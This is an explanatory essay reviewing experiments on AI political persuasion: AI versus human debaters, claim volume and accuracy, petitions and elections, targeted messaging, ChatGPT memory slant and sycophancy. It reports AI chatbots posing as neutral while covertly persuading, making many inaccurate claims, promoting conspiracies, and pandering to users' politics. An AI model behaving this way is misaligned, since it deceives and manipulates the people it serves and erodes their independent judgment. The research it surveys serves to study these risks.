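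For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The best individual in the first two experiments, one of these coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

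Debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking 95 seconds to do so, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, some people talked to an AI whose messages were roughly as short and slow as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This restriction cut the number of factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. People thought the slower AI made weaker arguments and said they learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference between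 AI and people.

AI's advantage seems to come from fitting more arguments into a quarter of an hour, not from finding arguments that a world champion can't. The experiment doesn't show exactly why this works, because the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together. Each extra claim might persuade a little, or more claims might raise the odds of including the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item.

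The setting favored the AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text with strangers, whereas canvassers often rely on meeting people face to face. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. The result therefore provides little evidence about how AI compares with a neighbor at the door or a union organizer whom people have known for years.

AI's lead over human campaigners was larger among people who knew less about the issue and those who initially agreed less with the position. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. Some of that gap arises because a person who already rates a position at 90 can move up by only 10. Even so, the lead comes mostly from persuading people who are not yet convinced.

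### More claims, more false ones

An AI that makes more claims can leave people better informed if the claims are true. In the levers study, an automated fact-checker with web access rated 466,769 claims made by AI models and judged 81 percent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent.

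Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a persuader combining the most effective model, training and instructions could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is roughly seven false claims and sixteen true ones per conversation, compared with about one false and five true.

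The falsehoods were probably a side effect rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In further support, training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without reducing their persuasiveness. Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy in these experiments, but developers do not have to trade one for the other.

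Listeners don't provide much of a check on false claims. In the contest with experts, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. If persuasion means giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, making 37 claims in fourteen minutes fits that definition poorly, because hardly anyone could inspect them all.

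An accuracy rule would help more on some subjects than on others. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and trusted AI more after talking to it. But telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A later correction could also undo the promoting AI's effect on beliefs.

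A model limited to true statements soon runs short of material when arguing for a conspiracy theory. In most political disputes, such as whether to impose a data center moratorium, both sides have plenty of accurate facts to use. Limiting a model to true statements in these disputes would probably remove its false claims but preserve most of its persuasive effect.

### Differences between models

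A study reported in March 2026 compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Instructions to concentrate on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly in half.

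The researchers also had another AI rate what the chatbots did in 4,790 of the conversations. Citing sources and figures was not clearly associated with how far people moved, while urging people to act was strongly associated with it. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may start urging action because the person already seems receptive. Citing a source also differs from making a claim, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the result of the contest with experts. But it makes it less likely that the number of claims fully explains how persuasive every model is.

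In the same comparison's second experiment, chatbots discussed immigration or the minimum wage and always argued against the person's existing view. They were considerably better at winning opponents over to the more liberal policy than at turning its supporters against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was 26 percentage points in the liberal direction and 12 in the conservative direction. Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four models tested, showed the same pattern, with effects of 17 and 8 points. These figures come from a yes-or-no measure of opinion, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

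The models may argue liberal positions better. But they were also trying to persuade different people in each direction, and the conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be unusually easy to move. The pattern could also be specific to immigration and the minimum wage, the only two issues tested. If the models do argue one side better, they would not only change opinions but also give the other side a grievance about AI on top of its grievance about immigration.

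### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on an opinion scale without giving anything up, so the contest with experts ended with a fundraising experiment to test whether AI could also get them to act. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK each tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had previously collected donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

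Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI got more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

The sums were very small, and people had only just received the money. Together, the 1,528 AI conversations raised about £325 more than neutral conversations would have. In its earlier work for the charity, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a fresh £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The experiment shows that AI can influence a real choice, but not that it could persuade people to give up money they would miss.

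Some of the same researchers studied political action more directly in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. Participants talked with an AI about a cause that had a real petition, such as stopping the risk of nuclear war, opposing facial recognition, or letting asylum seekers work. They could then sign the petition by entering a name and an email address, which went to the petition's website. Talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed by as much as 19.7 percentage points.

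The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, so this was not legitimate advocacy. A chatbot that disclosed its purpose might have collected fewer signatures.

The researchers found no evidence that effects on opinions and effects on actions were correlated. Information changed opinions, as in the earlier work, but it was not especially effective at getting signatures. The researchers also tried eight approaches designed to get people to act. All eight did so more effectively than the approach that had worked best on opinions, with only small differences among them.

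This limits what we can infer from the opinion studies. A model that scores badly on a test of changing minds might still be good at getting people to turn up. It also complicates the idea of making AI safer by having it make fewer claims per minute. That would probably weaken a chatbot's arguments, but the petition results give no reason to expect it to weaken a call to action.

Opinions also moved mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while actions changed mainly among those who did. This is what one would expect if people sign only what they agree with. An opponent who moves from 20 to 35 on the opinion scale still won't sign. A supporter at 90 has almost no room to move up, but may not have signed anything yet.

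A single chatbot can therefore soften opponents and activate supporters at the same time. Suppose a town has 500 supporters of a data center moratorium, who rate it at 80 on average, and 500 opponents, who rate it at 20. A chatbot arguing for the moratorium then talks to everyone. The opponents' average rises to 35 and the supporters' to 83, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 48. Meanwhile, the number of supporters who sign a petition rises from 100 to 250. These numbers are invented, but the directions of change follow the experiments. A pollster would find the town less divided, even though the council would face more than twice as many petition signers.

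Which effect matters more depends on whom the chatbot talks to. Both sides might soften if each camp uses its chatbot mainly to reach the other. If the camps use their chatbots on their own members instead, the chatbots will reach few opponents to soften and many supporters to activate. A chatbot could therefore calm one dispute and intensify another without any change to the model or its instructions.

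The experiments tested only half of that second case. Each issue had one petition, so the AI mobilized people for a cause but never against it. The experiments also can't show how one side reacts when it sees the other side grow.

Signing a petition takes less than a minute and carries almost no risk, and in these experiments the form was already open on the screen. Someone who blocks a construction road gives up a day and may be arrested, and someone who attacks a building must be willing to hurt people. A method that gets an agreeable person to sign a petition may have no effect on decisions like those. Petitions can even replace harsher tactics, since they give angry people a peaceful way to be counted. The other actions in these experiments, such as giving away part of a bonus or clicking repeatedly to earn money for a campaign group, were just as peaceful.

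## Whether questions of value move more easily than practical ones

The 9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is an average over 707 political issues, so it could combine big shifts on taxes with small ones on abortion, or the reverse. If AI moved opinions about values further than opinions about money, it would probably intensify ideological conflicts more. Four experiments around real votes offer some evidence on this, though the researchers designed them for another purpose.

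### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,306 Americans recruited in late August and early September 2024. Participants first picked the policy issue, or the personal quality in a candidate, that mattered most to them and explained their views on it. Each then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral, but revealed its real purpose before election day.

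Everyone then rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). People who had talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI. Because the two AIs argued for opposite sides, each moved people by about half that much on average.

The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the AI argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and Poland, where it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. They also ran one in the week before the November 2024 vote on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents of the measure talked with an AI that argued for it, and strong supporters with one that argued against it, though some in each group had a control conversation instead. Everyone else talked with an AI that argued for one side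 or the other.

| Vote | People compared | Conversations compared | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish president | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, people in between | 193 | For and against | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
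| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | For and control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | Against and control | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only the participants whose AI had the standard instructions, out of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in all. The others talked with an AI that was restricted in how it could argue or, for some of the Poles, one that had no detailed instructions on how to persuade.

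The 2.9-point effect in the presidential race is best compared with the 22.7-point gap on psychedelics, because both measure two persuaders against each other, while the 14.8-point effect on psychedelics measures one persuader against a control conversation. However, the 22.7-point gap comes only from people without extreme views, whereas a large share of the presidential participants started at 0 or 100. This rules out an exact ratio, but people clearly moved several times as far on the ballot measure.

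Only the presidential experiment had a follow-up. About 84 percent of participants returned, on average 41 days later, and roughly a third of each person's change in preference was still there. A direct comparison of the two groups suggested about a quarter of the original gap remained, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The large shifts on psychedelics might have faded faster or slower.

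### Voters who already agreed

The AI in the American experiment also tried to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. It had some success in encouraging its own side, but trying to discourage opponents had no significant effect. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris AI rated their chance of voting 2.1 points higher than Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump AI, and the corresponding difference for Trump supporters was 2.2 points. At least half of each group was already completely certain to vote. Among the rest, the differences were 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 for Trump supporters.

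Results elsewhere were mixed. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to vote, but Nawrocki's did not. In Canada, the randomized comparison found no significant gain for either party's supporters. Supporters who had been less than certain to vote did rate their chances 5 or 6 points higher after talking with their own side's AI, but people who give a low rating the first time tend to give a higher one the second time anyway.

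In Canada and Poland, the AI changed the candidate preferences of opponents more than those of supporters. Supporters had less room to move, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish persuading them from reinforcing their existing intentions. Some voters did become firmer, most clearly in how likely they said they were to vote. This resembles the petition experiments, in which AI mainly changed the opinions of opponents and the actions of supporters.

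### Why the presidential race moved so little

Party loyalty could explain why the effect was small in the United States, since people who see themselves as Democrats or Republicans have more at stake than their opinion of one candidate. But that loyalty would have to be stronger or more rigid than in Canada and Poland, where people were also choosing national leaders in partisan contests and their preferences moved more than three times as far.

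In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the article was then called, the researchers offer three other explanations. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris. The American race had two main parties, while the other races had more. The American AI also sent a mixed message to opponents, because it tried both to win them over and to discourage them from voting. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

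The American experiment also differed in that half the participants discussed a candidate's character instead of a policy. The gap between the two AIs was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and 1.9 in conversations about character. Whether a candidate has integrity or compassion is closer to a question of value than most policy questions are, so this suggests that values move less. The evidence is weak, though, because the policy topics included abortion and LGBTQ rights, and the difference had only borderline statistical significance when the researchers excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check. Even the policy figure is far below the Canadian and Polish results.

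Familiarity may also explain a pattern in the Massachusetts experiment. Among strong opponents of the measure, the AI raised support for legalizing psychedelics in general by 17.2 points and for legalizing drugs more broadly by 7.6. It did not significantly change their views on cannabis, which had been legal in the state for years, or on whether states or the federal government should decide drug policy.

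This is only suggestive, because the conversations were about psychedelics. Opinions on cannabis may not have changed because the AI had no reason to argue about it. Still, an argument about one ballot measure also shifted views on a broader principle, by about half as much. A persuader might therefore shift a general view about personal freedom by arguing about a specific law.

### Comparing issues directly

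Lin and colleagues broke down their Canadian and Polish results by the issue each voter had chosen, and the AI's effect varied between issues. These breakdowns can't show whether the AI has more effect on moral issues than on economic ones. Voters chose their own topics, so those who discussed abortion may have differed in many other ways from those who discussed the economy. The groups were also small. If the 766 Canadians had been spread evenly over the 17 topics, each topic would have had about 45 people, or 22 or 23 for each AI. The researchers added the breakdowns as exploratory analyses and recommend that future studies assign topics at random.

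At least one study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomized the topic in one of its two experiments, which involved 3,208 people in total. The study tested a warning about AI persuasion and found no significant difference between topics in how much the warning helped. This doesn't show whether the AI was equally persuasive on every topic, because a warning could halve the effect on each one even if the AI moved people 20 points on one topic and 4 on another.

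In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which found AI about as persuasive as people, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) also compared results by subject. They combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and attribute about 76 percent of the variation between the estimates to real differences between studies rather than chance. Subject alone did not explain this variation, and AI's persuasiveness relative to people was almost the same in politics as in health.

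When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the format, AI did worse in politics than in health, by 0.22 standard deviations. But all four health estimates came from single written messages, while the political ones included conversations. They also fitted five factors to only 12 data points, and warn that the patterns they found may be noise.

The meta-analysis would also miss whether opinions move more easily on some topics than on others, because it compares AI with human persuaders. Suppose AI and humans each move people 15 points on psychedelics and 3 points on a presidential race. The meta-analysis would show no difference between AI and humans on either topic, even though opinions moved five times as far on psychedelics.

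Other studies have looked specifically at moral views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) explains why one might expect AI to fail at changing them. Moral judgments depend heavily on intuition and feeling, so reasoned argument without emotional force often leaves them unchanged. According to the paper's title, however, AI did change them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports changes, which lasted.

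In the second study, people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9, then talked about it for five minutes with a chatbot that presented itself as a neutral ethics coach. The chatbot had instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down. This design can test whether AI can weaken a moral view, but not whether it can strengthen one, which might matter more in a conflict. Finding that moral views can change also doesn't show that they change more than economic ones.

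### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of these results is that ideological commitments resist persuasion because they are part of people's identity. Someone who changes her mind about her party or her faith may lose friends over it, which is unlikely if she changes her mind about an electricity tariff. The presidential result fits this reading, as does the finding, from exploratory analyses of the elections, that people who were more involved in politics moved less. So does the earlier evidence that people with sacred values are less open to social influence.

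Feelings about the parties give this reading little support. In Canada, people who talked with a party's AI felt 2 to 4 points warmer toward that party than people who talked with the rival party's AI. The American experiment found no such difference in feelings toward Democrats and Republicans. But preferences also moved much less in the United States, so a proportional change in feelings would have been about 1 point or less, which the experiment could easily have missed.

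The identity explanation fits less well with the results for the people who disagreed most. Strong opponents of the psychedelics measure moved 14.8 points. That is at least as far as one would expect people in the middle to move, since their 22.7-point gap works out at about 11 points in each direction. Lin and colleagues argue that their results contradict theories in which political motives blind people to unwelcome facts, since factual arguments moved many voters toward a candidate they had opposed. Still, people can strongly oppose a ballot measure without that opposition being part of their identity.

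The rival reading is that people are especially easy to persuade about visions of the future, because most have not yet formed views on them and facts can't settle the question. The evidence for these two reasons differs. The first fits the ballot measure well. Probably few voters had spent years arguing about psychedelics, and the AI could move voters who were in between, whichever side it took.

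The second claim has less support. Lin and colleagues instructed some of the AIs in Canada and Poland not to use facts or evidence, and these relied more on stories and metaphors. One compared the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. Without facts, the gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The fact-free argument for Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. Appeals to moral values were also relatively weak in the study of 707 issues. AI would probably be less persuasive in a dispute that left it no facts to discuss.

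But plenty of facts may still bear on a dispute that they can't settle. Nobody can prove that humanity should or shouldn't build superintelligence, yet a chatbot arguing either side can cite expert surveys, accidents and medical discoveries. However, both sides can also cite facts in many material disputes, such as figures in an argument over electricity bills.

Both readings could be right about different questions. People's views on a new question about the future might be easy to influence until parties and movements take sides, and then become nearly as hard to change as their vote for president. AI persuasion would then have the most influence early in an ideological dispute. But this wouldn't make ideological disputes easier to influence than material ones, because people can be just as undecided about a new tariff.

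### An experiment that would separate them

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to an ideological or a material version of the same dispute. Such a study could use a proposed data center moratorium. Half the participants would read that the dispute is about who pays for the power grid, and the other half that it is about what kind of future people should build. Each participant would then talk with an AI that argued for the moratorium, argued against it, or discussed something unrelated. At the end, everyone would rate the same proposal, worded the same way.

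The control conversations are essential because reading a description can change opinions by itself. Write T for the average final opinion of people who talked with a persuasive AI and C for that of people in the control group, with subscripts for the ideological and material versions. For the AI that argues in favor, the quantity of interest is

D = (T_ideological − C_ideological) − (T_material − C_material).

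A positive D would mean that the AI moved opinion further when people saw the dispute as ideological. For the AI that argues against the moratorium, the signs are reversed. The researchers would need to test both directions because one description might suit one side better. They would also need to keep the number of factual claims equal in both versions. Otherwise, the AI might do better in the material version only because there are more figures about electricity than about the future of humanity.

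They would have to repeat the test on several disputes, both new and old, and measure how firmly people held their views before showing them either description. If identity protects ideological views, D should be negative, particularly on old disputes and among people with firm views. If unformed visions of the future are especially easy to move, D should be positive on new disputes among people who haven't thought much about them. If D is near zero throughout but the AI moves people much further on new disputes than on old ones, the difference comes from novelty rather than the type of conflict.

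This study would be large but feasible. In the middle group in Massachusetts, opinions had a standard deviation of about 20 points after accounting for people's initial views. If opinions vary as much in the new study, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 19,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a D of 2 points. That is less than half the number who took part in the study of 707 issues. If half of the 19,000 held firm views, researchers could also detect an effect of firmness on D of at least 4 points.

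## Personalized messages and chatbots that adapt to the user

Most AI persuaders in experiments so far had little information about the people they were talking to. Campaigns and AI companies often have a great deal, and many people expect this information to make persuasion stronger and more divisive. Whether it does depends on the kind of personalization, since the word covers three different practices.

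The most familiar form of personalization is tailoring an argument to an individual. A campaign for a data center moratorium might write to a retired teacher about her electricity bill and to a young father about the world his children will grow up in. It would need facts about each person, such as age, job, party and current opinions. Tailored arguments would widen a divide if they helped each side strengthen the views of people who already lean its way.

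A campaign can also choose who receives a message without changing the message itself. This requires only a guess about which side people are on and a way to reach them, so a list of registered voters may be enough. The danger is that each group will hear only messages that harden its existing views.

In the remaining practice, a chatbot's everyday answers drift toward the user's views without any campaign being involved. The data come from the user's own conversations. Many chatbots have a memory feature that stores details from past chats, and users control it less than they might think. An analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, described in the journalism magazine CJR, found that the system had created 96 percent of them without an explicit instruction from the user. If two neighbors who disagree about the moratorium each get a chatbot answer that tilts their own way,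 they could end up further apart even though nobody tried to persuade them.

### Fitting the argument to the person

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared personalized and generic messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one about immigration with 1,862 Americans and one about politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 always tried to move people away from their existing view. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written for them using their answers to questions about their traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued its case or asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing.

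Nearly every version moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so tailoring could still have helped a little.

The study of 707 issues was large enough to find a benefit of that size. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They told the model how the person had rated the issue and why, trained models on conversations that came with nine further facts about the person, such as age and party, and used the same data to pick the most promising of several candidate replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of what the instruction to focus on facts and evidence added in the same study. No method added more than 1 point.

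*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) seems to contradict this. In the study, people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some debaters received basic personal information about their opponent. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had this information, but had no clear advantage without it.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares GPT-4 given personal data with humans, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. GPT-4 had a clear advantage over humans with the data and an unclear one without it, but this doesn't establish that the two conditions differ, particularly in a study with far fewer participants than Hackenburg and colleagues had. A smaller study can also overestimate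 a modest effect by chance.

Argyle and colleagues had another model summarize the core argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries largely overlapped across conditions. GPT-4 had mostly kept the same argument and changed how it presented it to each reader. This made for a clean experiment, but a campaign could also use different arguments for different people, telling a teacher about bills and a father about human extinction, and that might matter more.

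A chatbot that starts with no data about a user soon gets relevant information from their messages. For example, someone who writes that she can't afford another rate increase has given it a concern to address. A profile would then add little, which could be why Hackenburg and colleagues found such a small benefit from using one.

The evidence suggests that giving an AI basic facts about a person makes it slightly more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from better data. Argyle and colleagues suggest that repeated contact or background information that is hard to obtain might have a larger effect. A chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year could have both.

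### Choosing whom to address

Suppose supporters of a moratorium rate it 75 out of 100 on average and opponents rate it 25. Each side's campaign sends the same message to everyone it contacts. A message moves people who already agree with it 3 points further toward its position and people who disagree 10 points toward it. If both campaigns write to everyone and the effects add up, supporters fall to 68, opponents rise to 32, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 36. If each campaign writes only to its own side, supporters rise to 78, opponents fall to 22, and the gap grows to 56.

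These numbers are invented, but they show how targeting can matter even if tailoring the wording doesn't help. The experiments on tailored messages can't detect this effect because they assign people to messages at random, whereas a campaign would choose who receives each message.

A campaign with several messages can also match each one to the group it affects most. Argyle and colleagues describe earlier work that tested messages in advance and used machine learning to choose the ones that worked best on particular demographic groups. The same method could choose the messages that most harden a group's views. One part of a county might hear only that data centers will raise its bills, and another only that the machines inside them could end humanity.

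Targeting could therefore make it easier to turn a dispute over money into one over values. The campaign needs to persuade only the residents most receptive to the message about extinction, rather than the whole county. Other residents may never see that message, so they can't answer it.

A campaign whose supporters are in the minority can't win a referendum just by using targeted messages to harden their views. It also has to persuade people who disagree. Targeting therefore widens a divide mainly when a campaign wants turnout, donations or protest more than converts.

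### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Chatbot answers that drift to suit each user could divide the public without anyone intending it, writing a message or buying a voter list. Nobody has to find a way to reach people either, because users start the conversations themselves. Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8 and 40 percent, depending on how the question is asked.

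A Princeton team measured the drift in real accounts and published preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between October 31 and November 3, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent a set of questions through each person's own account. Some asked for information about local election news, the current administration, or the candidates' views on an issue, such as corporate corruption in the Ohio race. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas race if one cares most about the cost of living.

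Every account received each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the four answers from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). They were not told which answers had used memory.

The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary each time. For example, its answers to one woman might score 0 and +1 without memory and −2 and −1 with it. If we pair each answer from one setting with each answer from the other, the average difference is 2 points. But answers in the same setting already differ by 1 point, so only the other point counts as an effect of memory.

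By this measure, memory made a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. Turning memory on would therefore put the answers that a typical Democrat and a typical Republican receive about 0.17 points further apart. Memory changed the slant most in answers about news.

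Some individual changes were much bigger. Without memory, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, memory changed the score from −1.5 to 0. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but the Republican's became more balanced, so moving toward the user doesn't always make an answer more extreme.

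The judges found open recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The team found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and thinks the slant came from what the answers emphasized. Users would have trouble noticing the slant, since they see only their own answer.

The average effect is small enough that it would probably change few votes by itself, and the team measured only the chatbots' answers, not their effect on users' opinions. But the audit may understate how much answers vary between users. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location. The researchers also wrote the questions, and people who write their own may reveal more about what they want to hear.

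### Users who argue back

An audit with more argumentative users found much stronger drift toward users' views. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play Americans with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations about immigration, vaccines and election integrity. These simulated users never stated their ideology, but ChatGPT and Grok still moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, according to the paper's abstract. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme users, and a few conversations ended with the chatbot encouraging political action.

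The simulated users had instructions to debate the chatbot, try to convince it, and stop once they had succeeded or given up. Few people use a chatbot that way. The Princeton questions were single requests for information, which gave ChatGPT much less to agree with. Ordinary political conversations probably fall between the two, and people with strong views may be more likely to argue with the chatbot.

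A chatbot can adapt to a user's politics only if it can work out what they are. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 American college students a chatbot to use for two weeks, then had models explain political topics with and without their chat history. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations were 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views on a four-point scale than when it had not. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least roughly right for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 percent.

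Users can reveal their politics by stating an opinion or by saying who they are. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately, using 13 models and 450 policy questions. Some tests gave the model only a profile of the user, such as a description of older, religious, Republican-leaning voters, while others gave it only an opinion, with no information about who held it. The models that shifted toward users' opinions were not necessarily the ones that shifted toward their profiles, so a developer who trains a model to resist a user's arguments may not have stopped it from adjusting its answers to suit a religious user. However, the researchers asked the models for opinions, and a model that is only supplying information may shift less.

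### Whether agreement makes people more extreme

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement or flattery by a chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether movies are getting longer. The user is likely to get an encouraging reply, as is someone who asks whether movies are getting shorter.

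*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans on how agreeing and challenging chatbots affect political views. In the first, on gun control, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their views, a version that challenged them, or the ordinary version, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the agreeing chatbot made views 2.7 points more extreme and people 4.0 points more certain of them, while the challenging chatbot made views 2.3 points less extreme. Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly change extremity.

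The last of the experiments separated the effects of an agreeing chatbot's praise for the user's view from the effects of the facts it supplied in support. The facts made people more extreme, while the praise made the conversation more enjoyable. A later experiment on ranked-choice voting, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), likewise found that one-sided information changed attitudes strongly and a flattering tone changed them less.

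This makes slanted emphasis, the kind of drift the Princeton team found, more worrying than compliments. The team's finding is also the closest evidence on what a campaign could achieve by giving facts only to its own supporters. People are unlikely to correct for the slant, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' study considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and those that challenged them highly biased.

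The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,500 people a choice drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money, how much to share with someone else, or whether to support a public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, then made a decision either after talking with a chatbot or without one. The researchers defined polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions.

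Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking with it brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite. A version instructed to be even more agreeable lost most of this benefit, but it didn't drive the groups significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

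Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't thought of. On tasks with a correct answer, talking with it made people more accurate. This explanation fits unfamiliar choices better than gun control, on which most Americans have already heard the main arguments. The two studies agree more about ordinary chatbots than their titles suggest. The ordinary version didn't make people significantly more extreme on average in either study, and the harm that Rathje and colleagues found came from a chatbot instructed to agree.

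Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks in how much the chatbot narrowed the gap. This rare direct comparison does not support the idea that AI advice is more divisive when values are at stake. But sharing money in an experiment is very different from deciding which social order should prevail, and the participants did not belong to opposing groups.

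An AI that agrees with its users might do more damage once they are already in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone they knew and more convinced that they were right. In politics, refusing to reconcile is close to escalation. However, the experiments compared the sycophantic AI with one that pushed back, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out about an earlier version of the work, so they don't show that people would have been more willing to apologize if they had talked to no AI.

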